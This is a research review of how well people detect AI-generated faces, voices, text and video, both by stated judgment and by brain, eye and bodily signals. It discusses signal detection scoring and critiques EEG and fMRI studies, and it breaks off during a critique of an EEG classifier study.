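# Implicit and explicit human detection of synthetic media, and its use in overseeing AI

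## What are implicit and explicit detection, and how is each measured?

Synthetic media is audio, images, video or text that a generative AI model has produced or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that imitates a real person's face or voice, or that passes as a recording of a real person. To find out whether people can tell synthetic media from real media, researchers can ask them directly. They can also measure what a person's brain, eyes or body does while the item plays, and look for a difference between real and synthetic items that holds whatever the person answers. The two methods do not always agree, and some researchers have hoped that these measurements could detect fakes that people fail to identify when asked.

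In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) played short Mandarin sentences to 30 listeners, some in human voices and some in computer-cloned ones. After each sentence, the listener pressed a key to say whether the voice was human or AI, while 64 electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity throughout the trial. Each listener did hundreds of trials, before and after about twelve minutes of training with longer recordings correctly labelled as human or AI. The listeners' accuracy was poor before the training and hardly better after it. The way their brain activity followed the sound did not differ between human and cloned speech before the training, but it did afterwards.

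The key press is explicit detection, a person's stated judgment that an item is real or synthetic. The difference in electrical activity is an implicit signal, meaning a brain, eye or bodily response that differs between real and synthetic items regardless of what the person says. Schmidt (2015), in *Invisible Stimuli, Implicit Thresholds*, makes much the same distinction using the older terms "direct" and "indirect" tasks. In a direct task the person identifies or rates the stimulus, while an indirect task measures whether the stimulus affects behaviour at all. An implicit signal is not necessarily unconscious, because the listener may have noticed an odd vowel, dismissed it and pressed "human".

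The clones in this experiment came from GPT-SoVITS, an open-source voice-cloning tool. It needs only a short sample of someone's speech to read new text aloud in a similar voice, and training it further on a longer recording brings the voice closer to the original. Many of the artificial faces in this research come from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are pairs of neural networks trained against each other. One network makes images, the other learns to distinguish them from photographs, and the first adjusts until the second performs poorly. Diffusion models, common in newer image and video generators, start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left. Language models write text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or piece of a word.

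### Scoring what people say

Percentage correct is a poor score for explicit detection, because it mixes up how well a person tells two kinds of item apart with how fond the person is of one answer. Signal detection theory separates them. It assumes that each item leaves the listener with some amount of evidence, that this amount varies from trial to trial, and that the listener answers "AI" whenever it passes a cut-off. Let AI speech be the target. The hit rate H is then the share of AI items that the listener calls AI, and the false alarm rate F is the share of human items that the listener also calls AI. Sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) follow from the two rates:

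d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the listener performs at chance, and a d′ of 1 gives about 69% correct answers if the listener has no bias toward either answer. A positive c means the listener is biased against answering "AI", and a negative c means a bias toward it.

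Suppose a listener hears 200 cloned sentences and 100 human ones. At first the listener calls 80 of the clones "AI" (H = 0.40) and 25 of the human sentences "AI" (F = 0.25), which gives 155 correct answers out of 300, or 52%. After some training, the listener calls 150 of the clones "AI" (H = 0.75) and 60 of the human sentences "AI" (F = 0.60), which gives 190 correct answers, or 63%. Accuracy rose because the listener became readier to say "AI" in a test where most of the sentences are AI. The criterion moved from +0.46 to −0.46 while d′ stayed at 0.42, so the listener got no better at telling the clones from human speech.

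This is close to what happened in the voice experiment, where two-thirds of the sentences were clones. After training, Yang and colleagues found a significant shift in criterion but no significant change in d′, and they describe their listeners as readier to answer "AI". They suggest that the listeners may have learned the proportion of clones from the training session, or that they had begun to hear acoustic differences, and they take the change in the EEG as support for the second explanation. Both could easily be true, since a listener can learn that most voices are fake while the way their auditory system follows speech also changes.

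The criterion also matters for implicit signals, because researchers often want to examine the trials on which a fake fooled someone. In signal detection terms, a clone that the listener calls human is a miss. Schmidt points out that a miss shows only that the evidence fell short of that person's criterion. With a more lenient criterion, the same person might have answered correctly on the same evidence. So a brain response to a clone that the listener called human is not necessarily a response to something the listener failed to detect at all.

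### Why the two might come apart

A brain response could distinguish two sounds that a listener confuses if the early stages of hearing hold more detail than the listener's decision uses. Researchers usually cite reverse hierarchy theory to explain this, although it began as an account of vision. Cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond to an edge at one tilt in one place, while cells in higher areas respond to whole shapes and categories across much of the visual field. Hochstein and Ahissar (2002), in *View from the top*, proposed that explicit perception starts with those high areas and that processing in lower areas is at first implicit. In their account, practice then works down the hierarchy as far as the task requires. Ahissar and Hochstein (2004), in *The reverse hierarchy theory of visual perceptual learning*, argued that untrained people are typically limited by their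 access to the relevant information, which their neurons already hold.

Their evidence came from people who practised spotting one oddly tilted bar among uniform bars, in a display that a mask quickly covered. When the mask came late, the task was easy, and what people learned carried over to bars at new tilts. An earlier mask made the task harder. People then improved later, and their improvement did not carry over to new tilts or positions. This would be expected if the harder task had shifted learning to lower-level cells, which respond to one tilt in one place.

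Nahum, Nelken and Ahissar (2008), in *Low-Level Information and High-Level Perception*, extended the theory to hearing. Their listeners had to identify which of two Hebrew words was spoken in noise. In one condition, both ears received the same mixture. In the other, the speech reached the two ears in opposite phase, which gives the brainstem a very fine timing cue for separating speech from noise. With this cue, listeners could identify the words when the speech was 9 to 10 decibels fainter. This improvement matched a mathematical model of a listener who uses everything the early auditory system encodes, both for dissimilar words (*tamid* and *chalom*) and for words that differ by one sound (*tamid* and *amid*).

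Then the researchers shuffled the two conditions from trial to trial. The benefit stayed at 9 decibels for the unlike words but fell to 3.6 for the similar ones. The sounds had not changed and, by the researchers' measure, the task was no harder. Listeners could no longer use most of the cue, though their brainstems could still encode it. A task about the meaning of the words had much the same effect.

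The theory has weak points, several of which Ahissar and Hochstein discuss themselves. It infers where in the brain learning took place from how far the learning carries over. This assumes that each area has its own typical tuning, but the areas overlap a good deal. In some experiments, people also got better at judging a direction of motion after being exposed to it while they attended to something else, even though the motion was too faint to notice. These results are hard to reconcile with the theory's claim that attention drives learning.

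For cloned speech, the theory is only a possible explanation. Yang and colleagues did find an acoustic difference that listeners could learn to use, since human speech had stronger loudness fluctuations than the clones at rates between 5.4 and 11.7 per second. But if the early stages of hearing keep such detail all along, the EEG would probably show some trace of it before training, and the brain's tracking of the sound showed none. Perhaps scalp electrodes are too coarse to detect it. In any case, a response to an acoustic difference doesn't show that the listener has judged a voice to be fake, and testing whether it holds more information than the listener's own answer takes a separate statistical comparison.

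### What the instruments record

Electroencephalography (EEG) records, millisecond by millisecond, the voltages at the scalp that arise when large groups of neurons in the cortex are active together. These voltages are a few millionths of a volt, and the response to a single picture is usually too small to distinguish from other brain activity. Researchers therefore cut the recording into segments aligned to the moment each picture appears, and average them to get an event-related potential (ERP). For example, Wheatley, Weinberg and colleagues (2011), in *Mind Perception*, showed 20 pictures of each kind twice, which gave them up to 40 segments to average per kind and person. Speech has no single moment to align to, so Yang and colleagues estimated a temporal response function, which describes how strongly the voltage follows the changing loudness of the speech at each delay after the sound.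 The skull smears the EEG signal, which makes its source hard to locate, and blinks and movements easily swamp it.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is better at showing where in the brain activity occurs. It measures neural activity indirectly, by detecting the local changes in blood flow and oxygen that active brain tissue causes. In *Neural Signatures of User-Centered Security* (2014), Neupane, Saxena and colleagues imaged most of the cortex once a second, in blocks under 4 millimetres wide and 5 thick. The blood response takes several seconds to rise and fall, so they had to show each picture for six seconds and then wait another six. Participants must also lie still inside the machine, unlike when they normally browse the web or take a phone call. The team discarded the data of three of their 25 participants after quality checks that included head movement.

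Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures the same slow blood response by sending light of 700 to 900 nanometres through the scalp from fibres on the head. Detectors measure how much light comes back, which depends on the oxygen in the blood. Neupane, Saxena and colleagues (2019), in *The Crux of Voice (In)Security*, put the resolution of fNIRS at about 5 millimetres and its response time at 6 to 9 seconds. Participants can sit upright and move a little, but the light reaches only the outer part of the brain.

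Eye trackers photograph the eyes, usually under infrared light, from about 60 to more than 1,000 times a second. They record fixations, in which the gaze rests on one spot, and saccades, the jumps between them. In *Eye tracking study to analyze context encoding during phishing decision making*, 48 students sorted 50 emails, some of them fraudulent, while a tracker recorded their gaze. Longer first fixations and more saccades were associated with a greater likelihood of responding to an email. A tracker accurately records where a person looks, but a person can look directly at a forged web address without recognizing that it is forged.

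The pupil widens with mental effort and arousal, beginning within a few tenths of a second and often peaking a second or more later. It reacts far more strongly to light, so synthetic pictures that are slightly darker than the real ones will produce a difference in pupil size unrelated to authenticity. Skin conductance, or electrodermal activity, rises when the sweat glands of the hand become active. The rise starts one to three seconds after an event and takes several more to fade, so the items have to be spaced several seconds apart. Neither measure is specific to fakes, since a startling face or a difficult puzzle will also widen the pupil and raise skin conductance.

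### Decoding, averages and single trials

An ERP study compares average brain responses, while decoding uses a stretch of brain data to predict which kind of item the person was seeing or hearing. The researcher trains a classifier on many labeled stretches of recording, and the classifier fits a rule that separates the kinds of item. The researcher then tests the rule on recordings not used to fit it, because otherwise it could score well by matching chance patterns in the data. Cross-validation repeats this procedure many times, holding back a different part of the data each time.

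Moshel, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Are you for real?*, did this with photographs of real faces and faces generated by a GAN. Twenty-two students watched rapid streams of images, and their only task was to press a button when a dot turned red. The researchers left one pair of real and fake faces and one stream out of the classifier's training, then tested it on that pair in that stream, so it could not succeed by memorizing particular faces. For the more realistic fakes, the classifier's accuracy peaked at 52.1% about a fifth of a second after the face appeared, compared with 50% for guessing.

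That result was highly reliable across the group, but it is almost useless for judging a single face on a single trial. For example, if fake faces raise the voltage at some electrode by 1 microvolt on average, and the voltage varies between trials with a standard deviation of 10 microvolts, a single trial separates real from fake with a d′ of 0.1, or about 52% correct. Averaging 100 trials of each kind from each of 25 people, assuming everyone responds alike, reduces the noise in each group average to 0.2 microvolts (10 divided by the square root of 2,500), so the 1-microvolt difference is clear. Showing an item repeatedly, or to many people, recovers some accuracy, but someone who has to judge one phone call once cannot do this.

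Two analyses of the same recordings can also give different results. In the voice experiment, the temporal response functions differed after training, but decoding accuracy from the pattern across the electrodes stayed around 50%. So it matters how many analyses a team ran, as well as which ones showed a difference.

### Dolls and phishing websites

Researchers were looking for implicit signals before synthetic media became convincing. Wheatley and colleagues showed 19 students photographs of human faces, doll faces and clocks, and measured their brains' electrical responses. Between 175 and 200 milliseconds after a picture appeared, human and doll faces produced the same response, which differed from the response to clocks. From about 400 milliseconds, the voltage was more positive for human faces only, and the response to doll faces resembled the response to clocks. The researchers proposed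 two stages, a quick check for anything face-like and a slower one for signs of a mind, but acknowledged that human faces may just be more interesting.

Later studies make the timing somewhat less clear. *Robot faces elicit responses intermediate to human faces and objects* found that the early response to artificial human faces is close to the response to real ones, whereas *The Impact of Face Inversion on Animacy Categorization* describes early responses as somewhat sensitive to the difference. *Realness of face images can be decoded from non-linear modulation* used drawings that ranged from stylised to lifelike and found that EEG responses varied with realness, but it could not rule out simple visual features as the cause. These experiments found brain differences between faces that people could easily have told apart explicitly, such as a doll's and a person's.

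The other half of the idea came from research on phishing. A phishing website copies the login page of a bank or shop to steal passwords, and people are bad at spotting one. In an fMRI study, Neupane and colleagues had students judge pictures of such pages as real or fake. Several frontal regions and one parietal region were more active for fake pages than for real ones, even though the students' answers were poor. The researchers took this to mean that the students were trying hard but did not know what to look for. However, they also describe the comparison as between pages that participants *identified* as fake and pages they identified as real. If so, the activity matched the participants' explicit answers and is not evidence of any detection beyond them.

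A year later, the University of Alabama at Birmingham made a stronger claim, based on a study that combined EEG and eye tracking. It announced in *Research studies cyberattacks through the lens of EEG and eye tracking* (2015) that users' brains can subconsciously detect phishing attacks that the users themselves miss, and that future detectors could use neural activity. The group then trained a classifier on fNIRS recordings of people looking at real and fake websites. Its best area under the curve was 76%, meaning it ranked a random fake page as more likely to be fake than a random real one about three times in four. In 2019, Neupane and colleagues expected to find the same pattern with imitated voices, but they did not find it.

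## How well can people identify synthetic voices, faces and text when asked?

A brain response to a fake is surprising only if people cannot identify the fake when asked. In many experiments people do somewhat better than guessing, in some they perform near chance, and in a few they do reliably worse than chance. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) supports the usual view that people cannot identify fakes. It reviewed nine earlier studies of realistic synthetic faces and concluded that untrained people tend to perform near chance on the best ones.

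### Faces that pass as more real than photographs

Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, gave ChatGPT 96 photographs of strangers and had it invent a new person to match each one in gender, ethnicity, background and lighting. They then adjusted the brightness, contrast and blur of the invented faces by hand to match the photographs. Each of 110 people judged 96 faces, half of them synthetic, with no time limit and no feedback, and on average they got 43% right. The team also estimated accuracy with a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between faces. The estimate was 41% overall, with 62% of real photographs and 20% of synthetic images labelled correctly.

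These viewers tended to answer "real photo", but that bias alone would leave d′ at zero, and theirs was −0.50. Someone with no information about which faces are synthetic cannot reliably score below chance, so the viewers must have been responding to some difference between real and synthetic faces but mistaking which kind was which.

People judge some AI-made faces to be real more often than they judge photographs of real people to be real, an effect researchers call hyperrealism. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found this effect with StyleGAN3, a more recent GAN than most face studies had used. People recruited online spotted 31% of the synthetic faces, with a d′ of −0.49. The researchers also showed new volunteers one real and one synthetic face side by side and asked which was not real. A general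 tendency to say "real" cannot affect that choice, but ordinary viewers picked the synthetic face 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The proposed cause is that synthetic faces are too average. In face-space theory, the brain represents each face as a point in a space of many dimensions, with the typical face at the centre and distinctive faces further out. Real faces are concentrated near the centre, so a network trained on them tends to produce faces from that region. According to Gray and colleagues, Miller and colleagues suggested in 2023 that viewers find such faces familiar and take this familiarity as a sign that the faces are real.

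Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, tested whether synthetic faces fool people because they are closer to the average face. They used 400 photographs, 400 images from StyleGAN2 and 400 from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. They located 478 landmarks on each face and calculated its distance from the average real face of the same gender and race. The synthetic faces were closer to the average, but viewers' accuracy was unrelated to averageness in all 24 combinations of source, gender and race.

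Landmarks capture only the shape of a face, so an averaged skin texture could still matter. *Too good to be true* (Dunn and colleagues, 2026) instead compared faces using neural networks trained to recognise them, and again found that AI faces were closer to the average. People with exceptional face recognition were more likely to call a face AI if it was close to the average, which is the correct inference, while other viewers showed no such pattern. Synthetic faces seem to be more average than real ones, but neither study found that this makes ordinary viewers accept them as real.

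Hyperrealism is also far from universal. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), 172 adults aged 18 to 30 saw 20 photographs and 20 Firefly faces for 2.75 seconds each. They got 65.5% right, with a d′ of 0.85, and called 74% of the photographs real but only 43% of the synthetic faces. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026), 54 people were about 65% accurate on both kinds of face, even with the hair cropped out and the images in greyscale. All the real faces in that study came from one research database, so a consistent photographic style may have helped.

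Ivory and colleagues suggest that diffusion models may make less hyperreal faces than GANs do, but that doesn't fit Kramer's results, since Kramer and colleagues also describe their generator as a diffusion model. Differences in procedure may explain more. Ivory's participants first studied four labelled faces of each kind and practised with feedback, which might be enough to stop people taking signs of a synthetic face as signs of a real one. Kramer's participants had no such help, and the synthetic images they saw had been through the extra matching step.

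### Familiar faces, training and unusual ability

Viewers can compare a picture of a familiar face with memory, but in Kramer and colleagues' second experiment, familiarity mainly made people more willing to accept a picture as real. They had ChatGPT make new pictures of 100 celebrities, mostly Hollywood actors, and tested 115 people. Accuracy was 52% and d′ was 0.10, neither distinguishable from chance. Between the lowest and highest ratings of familiarity, accuracy on real photographs rose from 59% to 79%, while accuracy on synthetic ones went from 34% to 29%.

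Seeing other pictures for comparison helped more. Another 127 people saw each picture between two photographs labelled as real and judged 58% correctly, mostly because they caught more of the synthetic images. In the last experiment, 120 people saw three unlabelled pictures at a time and had to say which one, if any, was synthetic. They were right 41% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

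Super-recognisers are people who score far above average on tests of remembering and matching faces. In Gray's experiment, 63 of them had a d′ of 0.02, which is about chance, while ordinary viewers scored below chance at −0.49. Other volunteers first took a five-minute training that pointed out flaws in six synthetic faces, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and gave feedback on ten practice items. Trained super-recognisers reached a d′ of 0.74. Trained ordinary viewers reached −0.07, a real improvement but still no better than chance. Training also removed both groups' bias toward answering "real".

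This training works only while generators leave visible flaws. Super-recognisers' advantage may last longer. They gained at least as much from the training as everyone else, which suggests that they had been using other cues. Their advantage isn't large, though. Dunn and colleagues found that 36 super-recognisers beat a typical sample by 15% and a group of motivated, higher-performing controls by 7%. According to UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), the groups overlapped substantially and some ordinary participants outperformed super-recognisers.

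### Voices

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs. Three hundred listeners heard single clips, averaging about five seconds, and correctly labelled 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones. This performance is clearly better than chance (d′ of roughly 0.7) but poor protection against fraud.

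A separate group of 304 listeners judged whether pairs of clips were of the same person, without any warning that some voices were artificial. When one clip was a real voice and the other was its clone, the typical listener said "same person" 83% of the time, compared with 11% for two real people with similar voices. A clone can therefore pass for a particular person even when an alert listener would notice something artificial about it.

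Listeners did worse with the same company's clones in Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. Fifty listeners called 58% of clones and 62% of human recordings human, a d′ of 0.10 that did not differ reliably from zero. Another fifty heard "generic" AI voices, which imitate nobody in particular, and scored a d′ of 1.30. Differences in the recordings probably explain part of the gap with Barrington's study. Lavan and colleagues used short scripted sentences and removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both human and AI speech. In Barrington's study, the six clips that every listener classified correctly were all real, five were unscripted, and they contained mouth clicks and "ums".

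Ivory and colleagues used Lavan's voice clones and human recordings for the second half of their experiment, with the same 172 people who had judged the faces. Accuracy was 54.0% and d′ was 0.20, both slightly above chance. Participants' confidence was somewhat higher on correct answers for faces, but for voices it predicted whether they were right slightly worse than chance.

People who were better at telling real faces from synthetic ones were not clearly better at doing the same with voices. Face scores accounted for about 2% of the variation in voice scores, and the relationship narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .053). Ivory and colleagues take this as initial evidence against a general ability to detect what is real, and they advise courts not to assume that an expert in one medium is an expert in another. The advice is sensible, but the experiment could easily have missed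 a moderate link between the two skills, because each person heard only 20 human voices and 20 clones. With so few items, pure guessing would give listeners' d′ values a standard deviation of about 0.4, and the observed standard deviation was 0.45. Most of the variation between listeners was therefore noise that no other score could predict.

### Text and video

Readers without special experience are bad at identifying AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments, with 4,600 participants, in which people correctly identified 50 to 52% of AI-written self-descriptions. It also cites other experiments in which training raised accuracy on text from GPT-3 only to about 55%. Teaching experience helps a little at most. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, covers a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

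Some readers, however, are very good at identifying AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, hired nine people to judge whether non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words were written by a person or a language model. Each AI article had the same title and subtitle as a human-written one. The four participants who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, flagged 57% of the AI articles but also about 52% of the human ones. The five who constantly used language models for writing and editing caught 93% of articles by GPT-4o and wrongly flagged 3% of human articles (a d′ of about 3.3), without training or feedback. A majority vote of these five misclassified only one of 300 articles, half written by people and half by three different models.

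The experts' explanations show that they had learned which words the models overused ("testament", "crucial") and that human journalists repeat "says" where models use synonyms. The non-experts treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also thought correct grammar suggested a human author, when it actually suggested a model.

These results come from only five people, whose skill depended partly on familiarity with particular models. One of them, who had never used Claude, caught only 80% of its articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the same batch. Another caught five of 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none of 30 after the researchers had the model disguise its style. The other four handled both batches, but o1-pro is now two years old, and someone who can recognize its writing may not recognize that of its successors.

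A newer study of disinformation, *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), used even older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and found that detection also depends on what a text says. Participants recognised 58.6% of AI-written fake items as AI but only 44.6% of AI-written legitimate ones. They may have taken doubtful claims as a sign of AI, which would make accurate AI text harder for them to detect.

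People seem to do better with video, where there is more to check. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people correctly labelled 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes, but were equally confident about both. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found in *Is this real?* (2026) that people beat a detection algorithm on videos but had trouble with still images, which they tended to accept as real.

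### Are people at chance?

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024), the most recent meta-analysis, pooled 137 results from 56 papers and 86,155 participants and found that overall sensitivity was not significantly above chance. The preprint, titled *As good as chance*, described performance as "consistently at chance level", and the meta-analysis is often cited as proof that people are guessing. Its estimate for audio, however, was 62% correct, with an interval of 38% to 83%, based on only eight results. That interval is too wide to show whether listeners do well or badly, so it is not evidence that they guess.

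The searches for that meta-analysis ended in October 2024, before any of the experiments above on faces and voices appeared. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* covers 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and reports that accuracy varied widely but was generally close to chance. Results differ even between studies with very large samples. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2025) found accuracy below 50% on images among 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites another study in which 50,444 people correctly labelled 76% of synthetic images and 74% of photographs.

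The table orders the main results by sensitivity. Where a d′ carries the word "about", it follows from the group's average rates.

| Study and participants | Synthetic items | Synthetic labelled correctly | Real labelled correctly | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues, 110 people | Strangers' faces, ChatGPT | 20% | 62% | −0.50 |
| Gray and colleagues, 61 untrained people | Faces, StyleGAN3 | 31% | – | −0.49 |
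| Gray and colleagues, 63 untrained super-recognisers | Faces, StyleGAN3 | 41% | – | 0.02 |
| Kramer and colleagues, 115 people | Celebrities' faces, ChatGPT | 32% | 70% | 0.10 |
| Lavan and colleagues, 50 people | Voice clones, ElevenLabs | 42% | 62% | 0.10 |
| Russell and colleagues, 4 non-experts | Articles, GPT-4o | 57% | 48% | about 0.1 |
| Ivory and colleagues, 172 people | Voice clones, ElevenLabs | 51% | 56% | 0.20 |
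| Barrington and colleagues, 300 people | Voice clones, ElevenLabs | 61% | 67% | about 0.7 |
| Sulimani and colleagues, 54 people | Cropped faces, Generated Photos | 65% | 65% | about 0.8 |
| Ivory and colleagues, 172 people | Faces, Adobe Firefly | 57% | 74% | 0.85 |
| Lavan and colleagues, 50 people | Generic AI voices, ElevenLabs | 59% | 81% | 1.30 |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, 195 people | Deepfake videos | 72% | 79% | about 1.4 |
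| Russell and colleagues, 5 experts | Articles, GPT-4o | 93% | 97% | about 3.3 |

### What moves the score

How well people detect synthetic media depends on the generator, as the two kinds of ElevenLabs voice show, and on how researchers prepare its output. They discard images with obvious errors, match backgrounds and clean up recordings. A fraudster would do some of this too, though nobody knows how much. The three results for ElevenLabs clones range from 0.10 to about 0.7.

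Extra time seems to matter less than one might expect. Ivory's participants scored above chance after seeing each face for less than three seconds, while Kramer's had unlimited time and scored below chance. Among Gray's untrained participants who judged single faces, slower answers were no more accurate. Barrington and colleagues found that longer voice clips and unscripted ones were easier to judge, but the unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and a follow-up with 30 listeners could not separate the two effects. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to more or less time, so the comparison is only rough.

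Expertise has the largest effect in the table, at least for text. It seems to come from long exposure to the output of particular models, which a few minutes of training cannot replace. In Yang and colleagues' study, for example, twelve minutes of training with labelled voices did not raise listeners' d′.

The share of fakes is the least studied of these factors, because nearly every experiment uses equal numbers of real and fake items. In the closest evidence available, Lavan and colleagues played the same human recordings alongside different kinds of AI voices. Listeners called 81% of the human recordings human when they were mixed with generic AI voices, 62% when they were mixed with clones, and 72% when both kinds were present and two-thirds of all the voices were artificial. The kind of fake changed along with the share, so the effect of the share alone remains unknown.

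Outside the laboratory, fakes usually make up much less than half of what people see and hear, and people are not told to look for them. Suppose that one call in 100 uses a cloned voice and that a listener performs as well as those in Barrington's study. Out of 10,000 calls, the listener would flag 61 of the 100 cloned voices and about 3,200 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so only about 2% of the flagged calls would be fake.

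## Do brains respond differently to synthetic voices that listeners accept as real?

Sometimes they do, but the evidence is weaker than news coverage suggests. At least seven teams have recorded brain activity while people listened to human and synthetic voices. One team found no difference in brain responses, and another found a difference only after training its listeners. Two reported classifying the voices very accurately from brain activity, but their results may reflect the order of the recordings more than the voices. The other three found different responses, but one team's listeners could hear that the copies sounded less natural, and another team didn't ask its listeners whether the voices were real.

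### Imitations of a known speaker

The finding of no difference came from Neupane's 2019 experiment with near-infrared light, which played 15-second clips to 20 people from a university. The imitated speakers were Oprah Winfrey, Morgan Freeman and two people the listeners had never heard before. For each speaker, listeners first heard a minute of the real voice. They then heard four more clips of that speaker, four of someone else, and four made with CMU Festvox, software that converts a recording of one person's voice to sound like another's. After each of these clips, listeners said whether the voice was the original speaker's. The researchers had not told them that software might be involved.

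The listeners accepted 82% of the genuine clips and 58% of the converted ones as real. Blood oxygen did not differ significantly between the two kinds of clip in any of the five brain regions the team examined. The team also trained nine kinds of classifier on the brain recordings and scored them by F-measure, which combines the share of genuine clips a classifier finds with how often it is right when it labels a clip genuine. The best score was 53%, or 56% using only the most useful features, and neither differed reliably from guessing.

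Neupane and colleagues concluded that people may be susceptible to voice imitation "at a biological level", a result the University of Alabama at Birmingham publicised in *Are human brains vulnerable to voice morphing attacks?* But the measurements may have been too insensitive to detect a difference, since each person heard only 16 clips of each kind. As a check, the team compared brain responses to the original speaker and to a different human speaker, whom listeners rejected about two-thirds of the time. They found one significant difference (p = .029), in the superior temporal gyrus, a strip of cortex that processes sound. With five regions and two blood measures in each, at least one result that strong would occur by chance about a quarter of the time if the comparisons were independent. Measurements that barely detected a change of speaker could easily miss a subtler difference between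 genuine and converted clips. Listeners' answers did distinguish the two, with a d′ of about 0.7. The researchers warn that their result does not prove that the brain treats them alike.

Near-infrared light also cannot reach the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain that responds to rewards. Using fMRI, Roswandowitz, Kathiresan and colleagues (2024) found that it responded differently to real and synthetic voices, in *Cortical-striatal brain network distinguishes deepfake from real speaker identity*. They recorded four German-speaking men, then used the open-source software SPROCKET to make a fifth man's speech sound like each of them. Twenty-five people learned the four real voices from videos with names, then did a matching task in the scanner. In some blocks, they heard a real recording of one man, followed by 12 test clips that were either all real or all synthetic, and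 said whether each clip was the same man. In other blocks, they heard the same material but judged whether the words were the same.

When matching voices to a speaker, listeners were right for 87% of the real clips but only 69% of the synthetic ones. When matching words, they were right for 90% of the real clips and 89% of the synthetic ones. The right nucleus accumbens was less active when they matched synthetic voices to a speaker than when they matched real voices to a speaker or matched the words in either kind of clip. During the speaker task, their auditory cortex was more active for synthetic voices than for real ones.

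Roswandowitz and colleagues suggest that a real voice is rewarding because it fits what the listener has learned, while a copy does not quite fit. However, listeners found only the synthetic-voice matching hard, so the lower activity may reflect doubt about the answer. The researchers respond that listeners received no feedback and did not show the slowing that tends to follow a mistake people notice. They could also identify the real-voice speaker task, but not the word task, from the pattern of activity in the nucleus accumbens, although both tasks were easy. These are reasonable replies, but a listener can be unsure throughout without noticing any particular mistake, and the researchers themselves mention uncertainty as a possible cause.

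The researchers interpret the auditory cortex result as a response to artificial sound regardless of the task. That is hard to reconcile with the word task, in which the same synthetic and real voices produced no significant difference anywhere in the brain. But the difference between the two tasks in auditory cortex was not significant either, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the response depends on the task.

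Participants rated these copies less natural, likeable and trustworthy than the real voices, and the copies differed on four of seven acoustic features, including timbre and tiny fluctuations in pitch. The less natural a person found the copies compared with the originals, the larger the difference in that person's auditory cortex response, so the brain difference correlated with one that listeners could report. People can rate synthetic speech differently even when they fail to identify it as synthetic. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 listeners detected fully synthetic speech less often than chance, but their quality ratings still varied with the kind of speech.

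The scanner task also did not measure whether people detected a deepfake. Roswandowitz and colleagues treat rejecting a copy as a sign of resisting deception. But if listeners had been rejecting copies as fakes, they would have answered "different" too often, and so missed true matches at a higher rate than they accepted false ones. They missed 29% of true matches and accepted 30% of false ones. It seems more likely that the conversion blurred the differences between the four men's voices. The researchers also say their results show sensitivity to deepfakes rather than selectivity, because other ways of altering a voice might have the same effect.

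A third brain-imaging experiment comes closer to testing voices that listeners cannot identify. Skjegstad and Frühholz presented it at a conference in 2024, and Neuroscience News' *AI Voices Fool Humans, But Brain Responses Differ* reported the results. Forty-three people in an fMRI scanner heard human and AI voices in neutral, angry, fearful, happy and pleased tones, and judged whether each was natural or synthetic. They correctly identified 56% of the human voices and 50.5% of the AI voices, a d′ of about 0.16, but their brains responded differently to the two kinds.

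Emotional tone strongly affected listeners' judgments. According to SciTechDaily, listeners correctly identified 75% of neutral AI voices but only 23% of neutral human ones, so they called about three-quarters of neutral voices AI, whether they were human or AI. Differences in brain responses to human and AI voices could therefore reflect expressiveness unless the recordings matched closely in tone, loudness and length. These details are much harder to check in a conference presentation than in a full paper.

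### Classifiers that score above 90%

The most striking claims come from teams who trained classifiers. In *Human Brain Exhibits Distinct Patterns When Listening to Fake Versus Real Audio*, Salehi, Stefanov and Shareghi (2024) hired actors to record monologues, then replaced a short stretch of each with synthetic speech. Two participants listened with their eyes closed while 64 electrodes recorded their EEG, and pressed a button when they noticed a fake. The results come from one of the two participants.

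The team cut this person's EEG into 7,548 half-second windows, each overlapping the next by half. They trained a classifier on 80% of the windows and tested it on the rest. With randomly chosen test windows, its F-measure for fake speech was 0.97. When they instead trained it on the first 80% of the session and tested it on the last 20%, it was 0.19.

The random split makes the test far too easy. Because neighbouring windows overlap, about 96% of test windows would share a quarter of a second of recording with at least one training window. EEG also drifts during a session as the person tires and the contact between electrodes and skin changes. Each fake passage is one continuous stretch of time, so a classifier can recognise it from this drift without detecting any response to the voice.

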